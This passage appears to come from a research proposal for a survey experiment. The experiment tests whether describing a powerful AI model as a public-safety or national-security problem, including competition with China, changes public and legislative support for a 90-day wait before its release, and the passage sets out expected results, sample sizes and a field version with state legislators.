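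- The model is a public safety problem because it could cut off people's electricity.
- The model is a national security problem because it could damage the country's own grid.
- The model is a national security problem because China is building one too.

Everyone would then say whether they support a 90-day wait before an American company may release it. The wait has to apply to Americans, because people who fear China will readily support limits on Chinese companies. The results could distinguish the four views:

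| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Both security statements lower support for the wait, whatever the Pentagon thinks | Security framing works against restraint |
| Both security statements raise support | Security institutions bring authority that restraint needs |
| Only the statement about China lowers support | The effect depends on whether the threat is the technology or a rival |
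| The statements make no difference, but support falls when the Pentagon wants the model | Framing follows military value |

Participants might assume that anything China is building is useful to an army, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how useful they thought the model was. The study would need about 1,600 people for each statement, or 4,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Testing whether the statements have different effects when the Pentagon wants the model would take several times as many people.

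Researchers could send the same texts to state legislative offices, offer a draft bill imposing the wait, and count the requests for it. State legislators pass AI laws, so these requests would be closer to restraint than survey answers are. However, state legislators do not command armies and may care less than federal officials about what the Pentagon wants. Staff in Congress and the defence and intelligence agencies would be the best participants, but probably too few would agree to take part for the study to detect anything except a large effect.
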